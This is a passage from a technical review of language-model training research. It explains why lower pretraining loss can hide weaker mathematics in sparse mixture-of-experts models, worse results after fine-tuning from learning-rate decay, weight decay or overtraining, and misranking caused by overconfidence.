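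The other suggested cause, too little data per parameter, explains the decline better. Mathematics accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which the widest models reach with about 16 experts. Knowledge scores kept rising as tokens per parameter fell. In the table above, going from 8 experts to 128 cuts the average expert's training data from 31 billion tokens to 2 billion. Two billion tokens may be enough for an expert to store facts but too few for it to learn a general method.

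This would also help to explain why denser models had an advantage only when there were many active parameters. By the same estimate as before, the narrowest models have only 6.5 billion total parameters even with 256 experts. That still gives them 19 tokens per parameter, so they never go far beyond the peak. Models with 32 layers instead of 16 fitted the same pattern when Nakamura and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens per parameter.

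In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that experts train on separate portions of the data. They saved small mixture-of-experts models every 200 steps and checked which expert the router ranked highest for each token. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens had the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end more than 95% did. An expert that receives few tokens early on therefore may not receive the rest later.

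An unsuitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could have contributed to the decline in mathematics without being visible in the loss. Nakamura and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every model in the main comparison, but *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best rate depends on the fraction of experts in use. In a separate experiment with 16 experts, Nakamura and colleagues found that lower learning rates produced better mathematics scores at the same training loss and made little difference to knowledge scores.

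### Reinforcement learning and majority voting

Reinforcement learning after pretraining did not remove the weakness. Nakamura and colleagues trained the models for 15 passes over the GSM8K training problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Accuracy rose overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Training on MATH 500, a different set of problems, gave the same pattern.

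Majority voting didn't remove the decline either. Each model answered every problem 128 times, and its most common answer counted. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered, because the right answer can win with well under half the votes, but not when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. With more answers per problem, the decline shrank for models with eight active experts and grew for models with two. Changing the sampling temperature didn't remove the pattern, so overly random answers don't explain it.

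The reinforcement learning result is less certain than the voting result. When Nakamura and colleagues applied GRPO to the models trained without GSM8K-related data, the pattern changed somewhat, and they left the explanation for later work.

### The same pattern in programming

To test programming, Nakamura and colleagues trained another set of models on 95 billion tokens of Python code and 30 billion of web text. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, task loss again fell and then rose, and accuracy eventually declined while the training loss kept falling. As in mathematics, models with many active parameters did best with fewer experts.

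But the models trained on the same Python data four times, and Jha and colleagues found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. Among their smallest models, with 80 million active parameters, dense models could repeat the data about eight times with little damage, whereas mixture-of-experts models got noticeably worse at four. The damage grew with total parameters. Repeated data may therefore explain some of the decline in programming. It can't be the main explanation for the decline in mathematics, because Nakamura and colleagues used only part of each large source there.

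### Memorisation and reasoning

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Mixture of Parrots* that experts help much more with memorising than with reasoning, which may explain why extra experts lower the loss without helping at mathematics. They trained models to memorise phone books and measured the largest one that each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on total parameters, and one mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. When the task was to find the shortest path through an unfamiliar network of 50 points, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

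Their mathematical argument explains the difference for a transformer with one layer. Suppose the model has to determine whether two points in a graph share a neighbour. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, first has to compress the relevant connections into a vector as long as the model's width. The chosen expert works only from that vector. If the vector is too short, some of the information is lost, and adding experts can't restore it. A model with K experts and the same total parameters as a dense model is narrower by a factor of about √K, so with 64 experts it has about one eighth of the width.

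Memorising is easier to divide among experts. If a model has to store n unrelated facts, the router can send about n/K of them to each of K experts, and answering a question requires only the expert that stores the answer. Jelassi and colleagues prove that such a model needs about as many total parameters as a dense one but far fewer active ones. The proof about networks covers only a single layer, and a deeper model may solve the same problem in stages.

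Jelassi and colleagues found a similar division in pretrained language models. They trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 63 billion tokens. Scores on factual questions depended on total parameters, while scores on commonsense and mathematics depended more on active parameters. The researchers also compared accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data with accuracy on new problems. In all but the smallest models, the gap was larger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models with the same total parameters, which suggests that the mixture-of-experts models relied more on memorised solutions.

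These results fit Nakamura and colleagues' explanation but don't show the same reversal. When Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal validation perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models were better at factual questions and about as good at reasoning. Adding experts helped reasoning only to a limited extent, but didn't clearly harm it. The amount of training data may explain why the two studies differ. By a rough count from the published dimensions, even Jelassi and colleagues' largest mixture-of-experts models had about 15 training tokens per parameter, so few if any would have gone far past Nakamura and colleagues' peak.

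### Studies in which results followed the loss

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found a close link between pretraining loss and test error on language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, regardless of how sparse the model was. The exception was reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that this was because sparser models do less computation per token, and that the difference might shrink with larger training budgets.

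Their experiments compared models in a different way from Nakamura and colleagues'. They fixed the total training computation, which is roughly

C = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Under this rule, a model with half the active parameters trains on twice as many tokens. Nakamura and colleagues gave every model the same 125 billion tokens, so their sparser models had no extra data to train the additional experts. The tasks for which Abnar and colleagues found a close link also tend to test knowledge and everyday language, and Nakamura and colleagues' models improved steadily on such tasks. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

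Jha and colleagues also found that task results loosely followed validation loss. The table shows averages over five runs of their smallest models. The tasks are reading, commonsense and general-knowledge questions. The mixture-of-experts model has 64 experts, four of them active.

| Model and passes over the data | Training loss | Validation loss | Task loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
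| Mixture of experts, 1 pass | 4.26 | 4.46 | 1.78 | 28% |
| Dense, 1 pass | 4.57 | 4.81 | 1.93 | 28% |
| Dense, 32 passes | 4.27 | 5.48 | 2.63 | 26% |
| Mixture of experts, 32 passes | 3.17 | 6.32 | 3.11 | 28% |

Validation loss and task loss ranked the four models in the same order. Only the training loss was misleading, which is ordinary overfitting. The accuracies are close to chance and none of the tests was a set of mathematics problems, so the study has little bearing on whether a model's mathematics can get worse while its validation loss improves.

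*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) reports a reversal outside mathematics, mostly on questions about images, charts and documents. Its models include empty experts that do no computation, so the router can give some tokens less processing than others. As the share of empty experts grew, with average computation held constant, training loss kept falling, but the average score over ten tests peaked and then dropped. This comparison uses training loss, so it doesn't show that validation loss would also have been misleading.

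### Would more training data remove the effect?

If the decline comes from too little data per parameter, a larger training set should move the peak towards more experts. Nakamura and colleagues say this might happen. They trained one model, with a width of 2,048 and 2 of 16 experts active, on a trillion tokens.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
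| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

The extra data raised the ratio from about 18 tokens per parameter to about 140, and performance on mathematics still improved. A ratio of 20 therefore indicates the best model size for a given amount of data, at least at 125 billion tokens, rather than the best amount of data for a given model.

Mathematics improved much less than knowledge, probably because mathematical text made up a smaller share of the larger dataset. According to the paper's list of sources, that share was about a quarter in the smaller dataset and about 7% in the larger one. The dataset grew eightfold, but its mathematical text only doubled, from 32 billion tokens to about 67 billion.

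This run also does not test the sparser models, because 16 experts was already close to the peak. A useful test would compare models with 16 and 128 experts, both trained on a trillion tokens, which would give the 128-expert model about 19 tokens per parameter. If the 128-expert model did better at mathematics, too little data would be the likely cause of the original decline. If it still did worse, the cause would be sparsity itself or how the models were trained.

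Keeping mathematics at a quarter of a trillion-token training set would take about 250 billion tokens of mathematics, but the sources that Nakamura and colleagues collected hold about 66 billion. They would have to make nearly four passes over this text, and Jha and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four passes.

Much larger models can be very sparse and still be good at mathematics. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Yokota (2025), a co-author, described recent open models as very sparse and competitive with the leading ones. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, and uses 8 of its 384 routed experts for each token. It has more than four times as many active parameters as any model in Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment. Its success doesn't show whether a denser model with the same training data and computation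 per token would have been even better at mathematics.

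## Lower pretraining loss and worse results after fine-tuning

Nakamura and colleagues could detect their models' weakness in mathematics by testing them straight after pretraining. Other training choices lower validation loss, and often raise test scores, but make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Researchers have reported this for very long pretraining, for the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, and for the usual amount of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.

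### Equal loss with different flatness

Validation loss depends only on a model's predictions, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce them. Models with identical predictions can therefore respond very differently to the same change in their parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts their product, and the correct prediction is 1. Its error is zero if a and b are both 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1. Adding 0.1 to both parameters makes the product 1.21 in the first case and 2.02 in the second, so the squared error rises to about 0.04 in the first case and 1.04 in the second.

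The version with 10 and 0.1 is sharper, which means that its loss rises faster when its parameters change slightly. The opposite of sharpness is flatness. Researchers often measure sharpness by adding up the second derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter:

Sharpness = Σ ∂²L / ∂θ_i²

In the example this sum is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the flatter version and 200 for the sharper one.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that the flatness of the loss around a model's weights tracked downstream results among models with nearly the same pretraining loss. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial sentences generated from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Models with 9 million to 950 million parameters all reached validation losses between 3.204 and 3.208, but the accuracy of probes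 for grammatical structure ranged from the low 40s to about 50%. The flatter models generally scored higher. Other researchers have since tested flatness as a predictor on many more models.

Even a model with the lowest possible pretraining loss can be a poor starting point for other tasks. Liu and colleagues considered a look-up table that reaches this loss by giving the exact probability of every hidden word, with no other internal representation of the sentence. A probe trained on the table scored only 71.2% on one grammar task, while a probe trained on an ordinary transformer with a loss of 3.204 scored 89.9%.

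They also trained a model on real books, with and without two standard techniques for preventing overfitting. Both versions had a loss of 1.85, but the one without them scored 1.4 points lower after fine-tuning on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. When the researchers replaced the two techniques with a method that favours flatness, the loss rose to 1.89 and the score recovered completely.

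### More pretraining and worse fine-tuned models

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, downstream accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can also do harm. Past a certain point, more pretraining still improves the model itself but worsens versions of it that have been fine-tuned or otherwise modified. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They see no contradiction with Liu and colleagues' results, because pretraining on web text rarely continues until the loss stops falling.

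Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily on every test as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that teaches models to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

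The harm depended on what the researchers measured. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving performance on that task. But checkpoints with more pretraining also forgot more of their earlier abilities, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the longest-trained ones ended up worse than earlier ones.

### Added noise and the U-shaped curve

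All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run, in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had trained on more text and also had a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

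They first disturbed the models with random noise instead of fine-tuning them:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the list of parameters and γ sets the amount of noise. The matrix Σ scales each parameter's noise to the spread of its random starting values. The researchers then measured perplexity on C4, the web text they had used for pretraining. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. The invented numbers below show how this produces a U-shaped curve.

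| Pretraining tokens | Perplexity before noise | Increase from noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| 16 billion | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 64 billion | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| 128 billion | 45 | 18 | 63 |

Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so the model with added noise improves too. Later, the improvement slows while the sensitivity keeps growing, and the model with added noise gets worse. This turning point comes earlier when more noise is added.

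Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple network that multiplies two d × d matrices. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which costs 2dγ²σ. In the idealised case, the loss after noise therefore changes by

σ(2dγ² − σ)

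If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss after noise by 0.8, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. So learning a feature weaker than 0.2 improves the model only if nobody changes the model afterwards.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern as noise, and the turning point came earlier at higher rates. Developers normally tune the rate, though, and can use a lower one for a more sensitive model. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best on the new task, very long pretraining still led to worse perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, Python code and two classification datasets. Results on the new task got worse in only two of the six cases, both classification. An even lower rate could reduce the forgetting, but the model would then learn the new task less well.

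### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining reliably reduces the loss. One account compares the loss landscape to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the parameters travel downstream but bounce between the valley's sides. A lower rate lets them settle near the floor, where the loss is lower.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this improvement survives fine-tuning. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. One model of each size kept a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and six others lowered it to 10% of its peak or to zero on different schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instructions, trying a range of learning rates for each.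 The table compares the constant-rate models with the models with decayed rates that did best after fine-tuning.

| Model | Validation loss | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, constant | 2.431 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion, best with decay | 2.364 | 83.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion, constant | 2.119 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
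| 8 billion, best with decay | 1.992 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 53.9 |

The models trained at the constant rate had validation losses above the lowest for their size, by 0.071 for the smaller model and 0.127 for the larger. A developer choosing by loss would have rejected both, but after fine-tuning they had the highest averages, by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger.

The gains came mostly from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, were slightly lower. Yano and colleagues used AlpacaEval both to pick each model's fine-tuning rate and as part of the final average, and they give one score per model with no repeated runs, so a lead of 0.3 points means little by itself. But the constant rate also came first in four further comparisons, which added a second stage of pretraining, extended the first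 to 2 trillion tokens, or did both, and chance would very rarely put the same schedule first all six times.

The difference was much larger in one of those comparisons, in which Yano and colleagues gave two of their 8-billion-parameter models a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality data and lowered the learning rate during that stage for only one of them. Before fine-tuning, the model with the constant rate solved 52.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the model with the decaying rate solved 53.9%. After fine-tuning at the same learning rate, they solved 54.7% and 34.5% respectively. The prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards, which may explain part of the drop, but the change was the same for both models.

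GSM8K also accounts for the whole advantage of the constant rate in that comparison. The model trained at a constant rate averaged about a point higher over seven tests than the best model with decay, but without GSM8K both would have averaged about 43.0.

Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning lowered the learning rate to zero for every model, so the models pretrained at a constant rate still went through decay, only later. If decay mainly lets the parameters settle, these models could have made up some of the difference during fine-tuning. That would explain why their higher pretraining loss did little harm, but not why they ended up better than the others.

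### Larger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, the shrinking step is

θ_new = θ′ − ηλθ

where θ is the parameter before the update, θ′ is its value after the ordinary training step, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the common default of λ = 0.1, each step shrinks parameters by 0.003%. Over tens of thousands of steps, this has a considerable effect.

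Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of models with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on six reasoning datasets. The table shows which of these values gave the lowest validation loss and which gave the best average results after fine-tuning.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ by validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
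| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing weight decay by validation loss gave too small a value in four of the five groups. The reversal was clearest in the last group, where validation loss was 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0, but the two models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. That group had only three models, so its best weight decay is a rough estimate.

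In the other groups, too, the researchers compared at most ten models, and lower loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning, with the reversals as exceptions. Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and other settings in both stages and still found that larger weight decay helped. They caution that for very large models or much longer pretraining, a markedly lower loss may help more than being easier to fine-tune.

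Han and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Larger weight decay made it easier for probes to read a text's topic and sentiment from the model's activations, so the model may have had less left to learn during fine-tuning. It also simplified the matrices that control attention, which might make the model less likely to fit accidental details of its pretraining data. Finally, it narrowed the gap between training loss and validation loss, a sign of less memorisation. All three changes accompanied better fine-tuning, but the study did not isolate any of them as the cause.

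Flatness might also play a part. In the two-parameter example, weight decay would favour a = b = 1, because the squares of the parameters add up to 2 instead of 100. But Han and colleagues measured how well models learned new tasks. Most of the evidence on sharpness concerns how much models forget, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How learning-rate decay leads to forgetting

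Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace a path from the learning rate in pretraining to forgetting in fine-tuning. It starts with a limit on how sharp a region training can settle in. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − ηc

If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1. Each step then overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side, until the parameters leave the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters can stay only in valleys with a curvature below 20. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in much sharper valleys. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved the same rule holds for them.

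They therefore measured sharpness in the public checkpoints of five language models by adding noise to the parameters and recording how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In Yano and colleagues' own runs, models trained with learning-rate decay ended two to three times as sharp as those trained without it.

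Rofin and colleagues link sharpness to forgetting. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 at a fixed learning rate and compared each checkpoint's general abilities before and after. The loss of ability jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations about equally at every checkpoint before that point, and much more at later ones.

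To explain why sharpness has this effect, they looked at single steps of fine-tuning. The change in the representations grows in proportion to the length of the step, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size s lowers the fine-tuning loss by 2s − s². A step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.75 and a step of 1 lowers it by 1, so doubling the step doubles the change in the representations but lowers the loss by only a third more. In a sharper model, the returns diminish sooner. If the formula is 2s − 1.5s², a step of 0.5 lowers the loss by only 0.625, so the model needs more steps, and more change to its representations, to learn the same amount.

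The same reasoning implies that a higher learning rate in fine-tuning should cause more forgetting, even when the model learns the new task equally well. Rofin and colleagues found this in four models with about 1 billion parameters each. At any given training loss on the instruction data, the models fine-tuned with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. This suggests fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task.

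The fine-tuning rates that worked best for Yano and colleagues fit this account. Their 1-billion-parameter model without decay did best with a rate of 0.0003, while all six models with decay did best with 0.0001, as one would expect if sharper models tolerate only smaller steps. The evidence for a direct link between sharpness and final scores is weaker. The correlation across these seven models was −0.71, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard with so few models.

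The timing in SmolLM3 is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. Developers often change the training data when they lower the learning rate, as OLMo 2's did, and the new data could also affect forgetting. Yano and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point because it used the same data for every schedule.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining. This is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer pretraining. One possible explanation is that a longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow. Pretraining models for different lengths of time at the same constant learning rate, and then fine-tuning them,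 would show how much the number of tokens matters without decay.

### Pretraining for flatness

If sharpness causes forgetting, training a flatter model should prevent some of it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this directly. They start from an approximation for how much the pretraining loss rises during fine-tuning:

Forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

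Δ is the change in the parameters, ‖Δ‖ is its length and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along Δ. The approximation assumes that pretraining ended near a minimum, so only the curvature matters for small changes. Doubling ‖Δ‖ quadruples the forgetting, and halving κ halves it.

To reduce the curvature, they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the same method that Liu and colleagues had used on books. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current parameters. SAM lowers the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

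minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Each update first takes a small step that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. SAM gave a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss than the standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model of each kind on program code until both had learned it equally well. The pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the standard model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM models also forgot less than standard models with equal pretraining loss, so the difference wasn't merely due to SAM training more slowly and stopping before the harmful stage.

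The best learning-rate schedule again depended on the goal. With the standard optimiser, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest loss, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best combination of learning and remembering. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even where they raised the pretraining loss.

Besides fine-tuning models, developers often compress them by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which shifts all the parameters slightly. When Watts and colleagues compressed models trained on 24 billion tokens to 4 bits per parameter, the pretraining loss rose by 0.14 for those trained with the standard optimiser and by 0.08 for those trained with SAM.

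A larger test started with OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and continued for 50 billion more, once in the standard way and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the standard version scored 43.2 on average and the SAM version 42.9. The SAM version then forgot 31% less during fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. These reductions may amount to only a few points. If the standard model lost three points, for example, a 31% reduction would save about one. The results on a fourth dataset, about music, are unclear because the paper's description of the experiment reports less forgetting but its conclusion reports no improvement.

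The curvature formula was only roughly right. It usually predicted more forgetting than Watts and colleagues observed, and the error grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. They did find lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning in the SAM models, which supports their explanation. But sharpness also depends on how a network divides a calculation among its parameters, as in the example with a and b, so a single sharpness figure isn't a fair way to compare models of different designs.

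Developers can also reduce forgetting without changing pretraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay, which mixes some of the pretraining data into fine-tuning, significantly reduced the increase in loss on general web text. Replay would make it less risky to choose a pretrained model by its loss if it mostly helped sharp models, but flat models would keep their advantage if it helped both equally.

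### Larger models and shorter training runs

Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is the strongest objection to treating it as a practical concern. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, the larger model would have needed more than 17 trillion tokens to show it. But nobody has shown that the ratio determines this, and larger models may be more robust.

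Learning-rate decay seems to cause harm even without such long training. Yano and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models on only about 60 tokens per parameter, and a constant rate had a larger advantage in these models than in the smaller ones. Long pretraining and learning-rate decay may both make a model sharper, but evidence about one doesn't show how much the other matters.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with OLMo-1B's checkpoints by training a separate billion-parameter model for each amount of data and completing the learning-rate decay for each one. They pretrained on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens, trained further on mathematical text and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The share of test problems for which the most common of 16 answers was correct rose from 8% at 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to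 17% at 320 billion.

On tasks unlike the fine-tuning data, such as reasoning about code and tables, some scores fell after 160 billion tokens of pretraining. Between 160 billion and 320 billion tokens, majority-vote accuracy fell from 25.6% to 24.8%, while single-answer accuracy rose from 23.8% to 25.3%. These small, inconsistent differences only partly support Springer and colleagues. They are better evidence that further pretraining had stopped helping than that it had started to hurt.

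### After reinforcement learning

Developers of current models usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but much of the evidence on overtraining stops before that stage. Qi and colleagues included it, training their fine-tuned models on another 100,000 mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers. The table shows results for the two longest pretraining runs. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

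| Test after reinforcement learning | 160 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, single answer | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics, majority vote | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics, pass@16 | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Other reasoning, single answer | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| Other reasoning, majority vote | 31.6% | 29.9% |
| Other reasoning, pass@16 | 64.9% | 62.6% |

Doubling the pretraining data improved the trained skill but slightly hurt the others when the researchers sampled several answers. Greater forgetting would explain this pattern, but declines of about two points in a single pair of models could have other causes.

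The main contrary evidence comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model of a given size, longer pretraining consistently gave better results after fine-tuning. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, validation loss after pretraining predicted the final score well. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

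Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Those runs stopped at about 200 tokens per parameter, far short of the point where OLMo-1B began to decline. They also measured success on puzzles and mathematics, which closely matched the pretraining data, so the tests would not have shown whether the model forgot other skills. The results are good evidence that loss ranks models correctly at moderate lengths of training, when the models differ in size and amount of data. The study didn't test models that differ in learning-rate decay or weight decay.

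Reinforcement learning may also cause less forgetting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models trained on their own sampled answers kept their predictions close to those of the original model, and so forgot less. If their parameters also move less, the formula from Watts and colleagues predicts less harm from sharpness. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar parameters, and Watts and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question.

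Too much fine-tuning can cause a similar problem during reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model less when they had first fine-tuned it many times on the same examples. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that excessively fine-tuned models barely changed or improved during reinforcement learning, despite receiving large training signals. Picking the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best scores could therefore repeat the mistake of picking a pretrained model by its loss. Researchers could test whether the advantage of a constant learning rate lasts through both stages by applying the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Yano and colleagues' models trained with and without decay.

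## Confident errors and averages over long texts

In the cases so far, a change in training data, design or settings weakened a model in ways its loss didn't show. The loss formula can also cause wrong rankings of models by itself. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model that is right more often can have the higher loss. It is also averaged over every token, so a few decisive mistakes in a long text barely change the average.

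### Accuracy and confidence

Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first is right 70% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.70. The second is right 75% of the time and always gives its chosen answer 0.95. If a is a model's accuracy and c its confidence, its loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The loss is 0.61 for the first model and 0.79 for the second, so a developer choosing by loss would pick the first, which is less accurate. The second model's loss on each mistake is 3.00, compared with 1.20 for the first.

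A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it gives an answer a probability of 0.70, it is right about 70% of the time. At any given accuracy, a calibrated model has the lowest loss. With a confidence of 0.75, the second model's loss would be 0.56, so 0.23 of its actual loss comes from overconfidence. A higher temperature would lower its confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. A developer who chose the best temperature for each model before comparing their losses would therefore pick the better model here.

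People who act on the probabilities, such as a doctor weighing a risk, have good reason to want a calibrated model. But someone who uses only the answers would be better off with the second model, even if a program samples the answers according to their probabilities. With sampling, the first model would be right 58% of the time and the second 72.5%.

### The accuracy needed to justify more confidence

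Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how much a model's accuracy must rise to make up for higher confidence. If the old model has loss L and the new one has confidence c′, the two losses are equal when the new model's accuracy is

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

The table applies this to the first model above, which is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70.

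| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy it needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

Plotting these pairs gives a curve of equal perplexity. Any model below the curve has a higher loss than the original, even if it is more accurate. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1, because one mistake with complete confidence gives an infinite loss.

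A less accurate model can also have a lower loss when the more accurate one is not confident enough. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55, while one that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50.

These curves are for a model that is equally confident about every question. Real models aren't, so the curves show how a wrong choice can happen but not how often it does.

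To see how often it happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to compute parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers rarely learn a version of this simple rule that works on strings longer than those in training. The researchers trained on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested each one on new strings.

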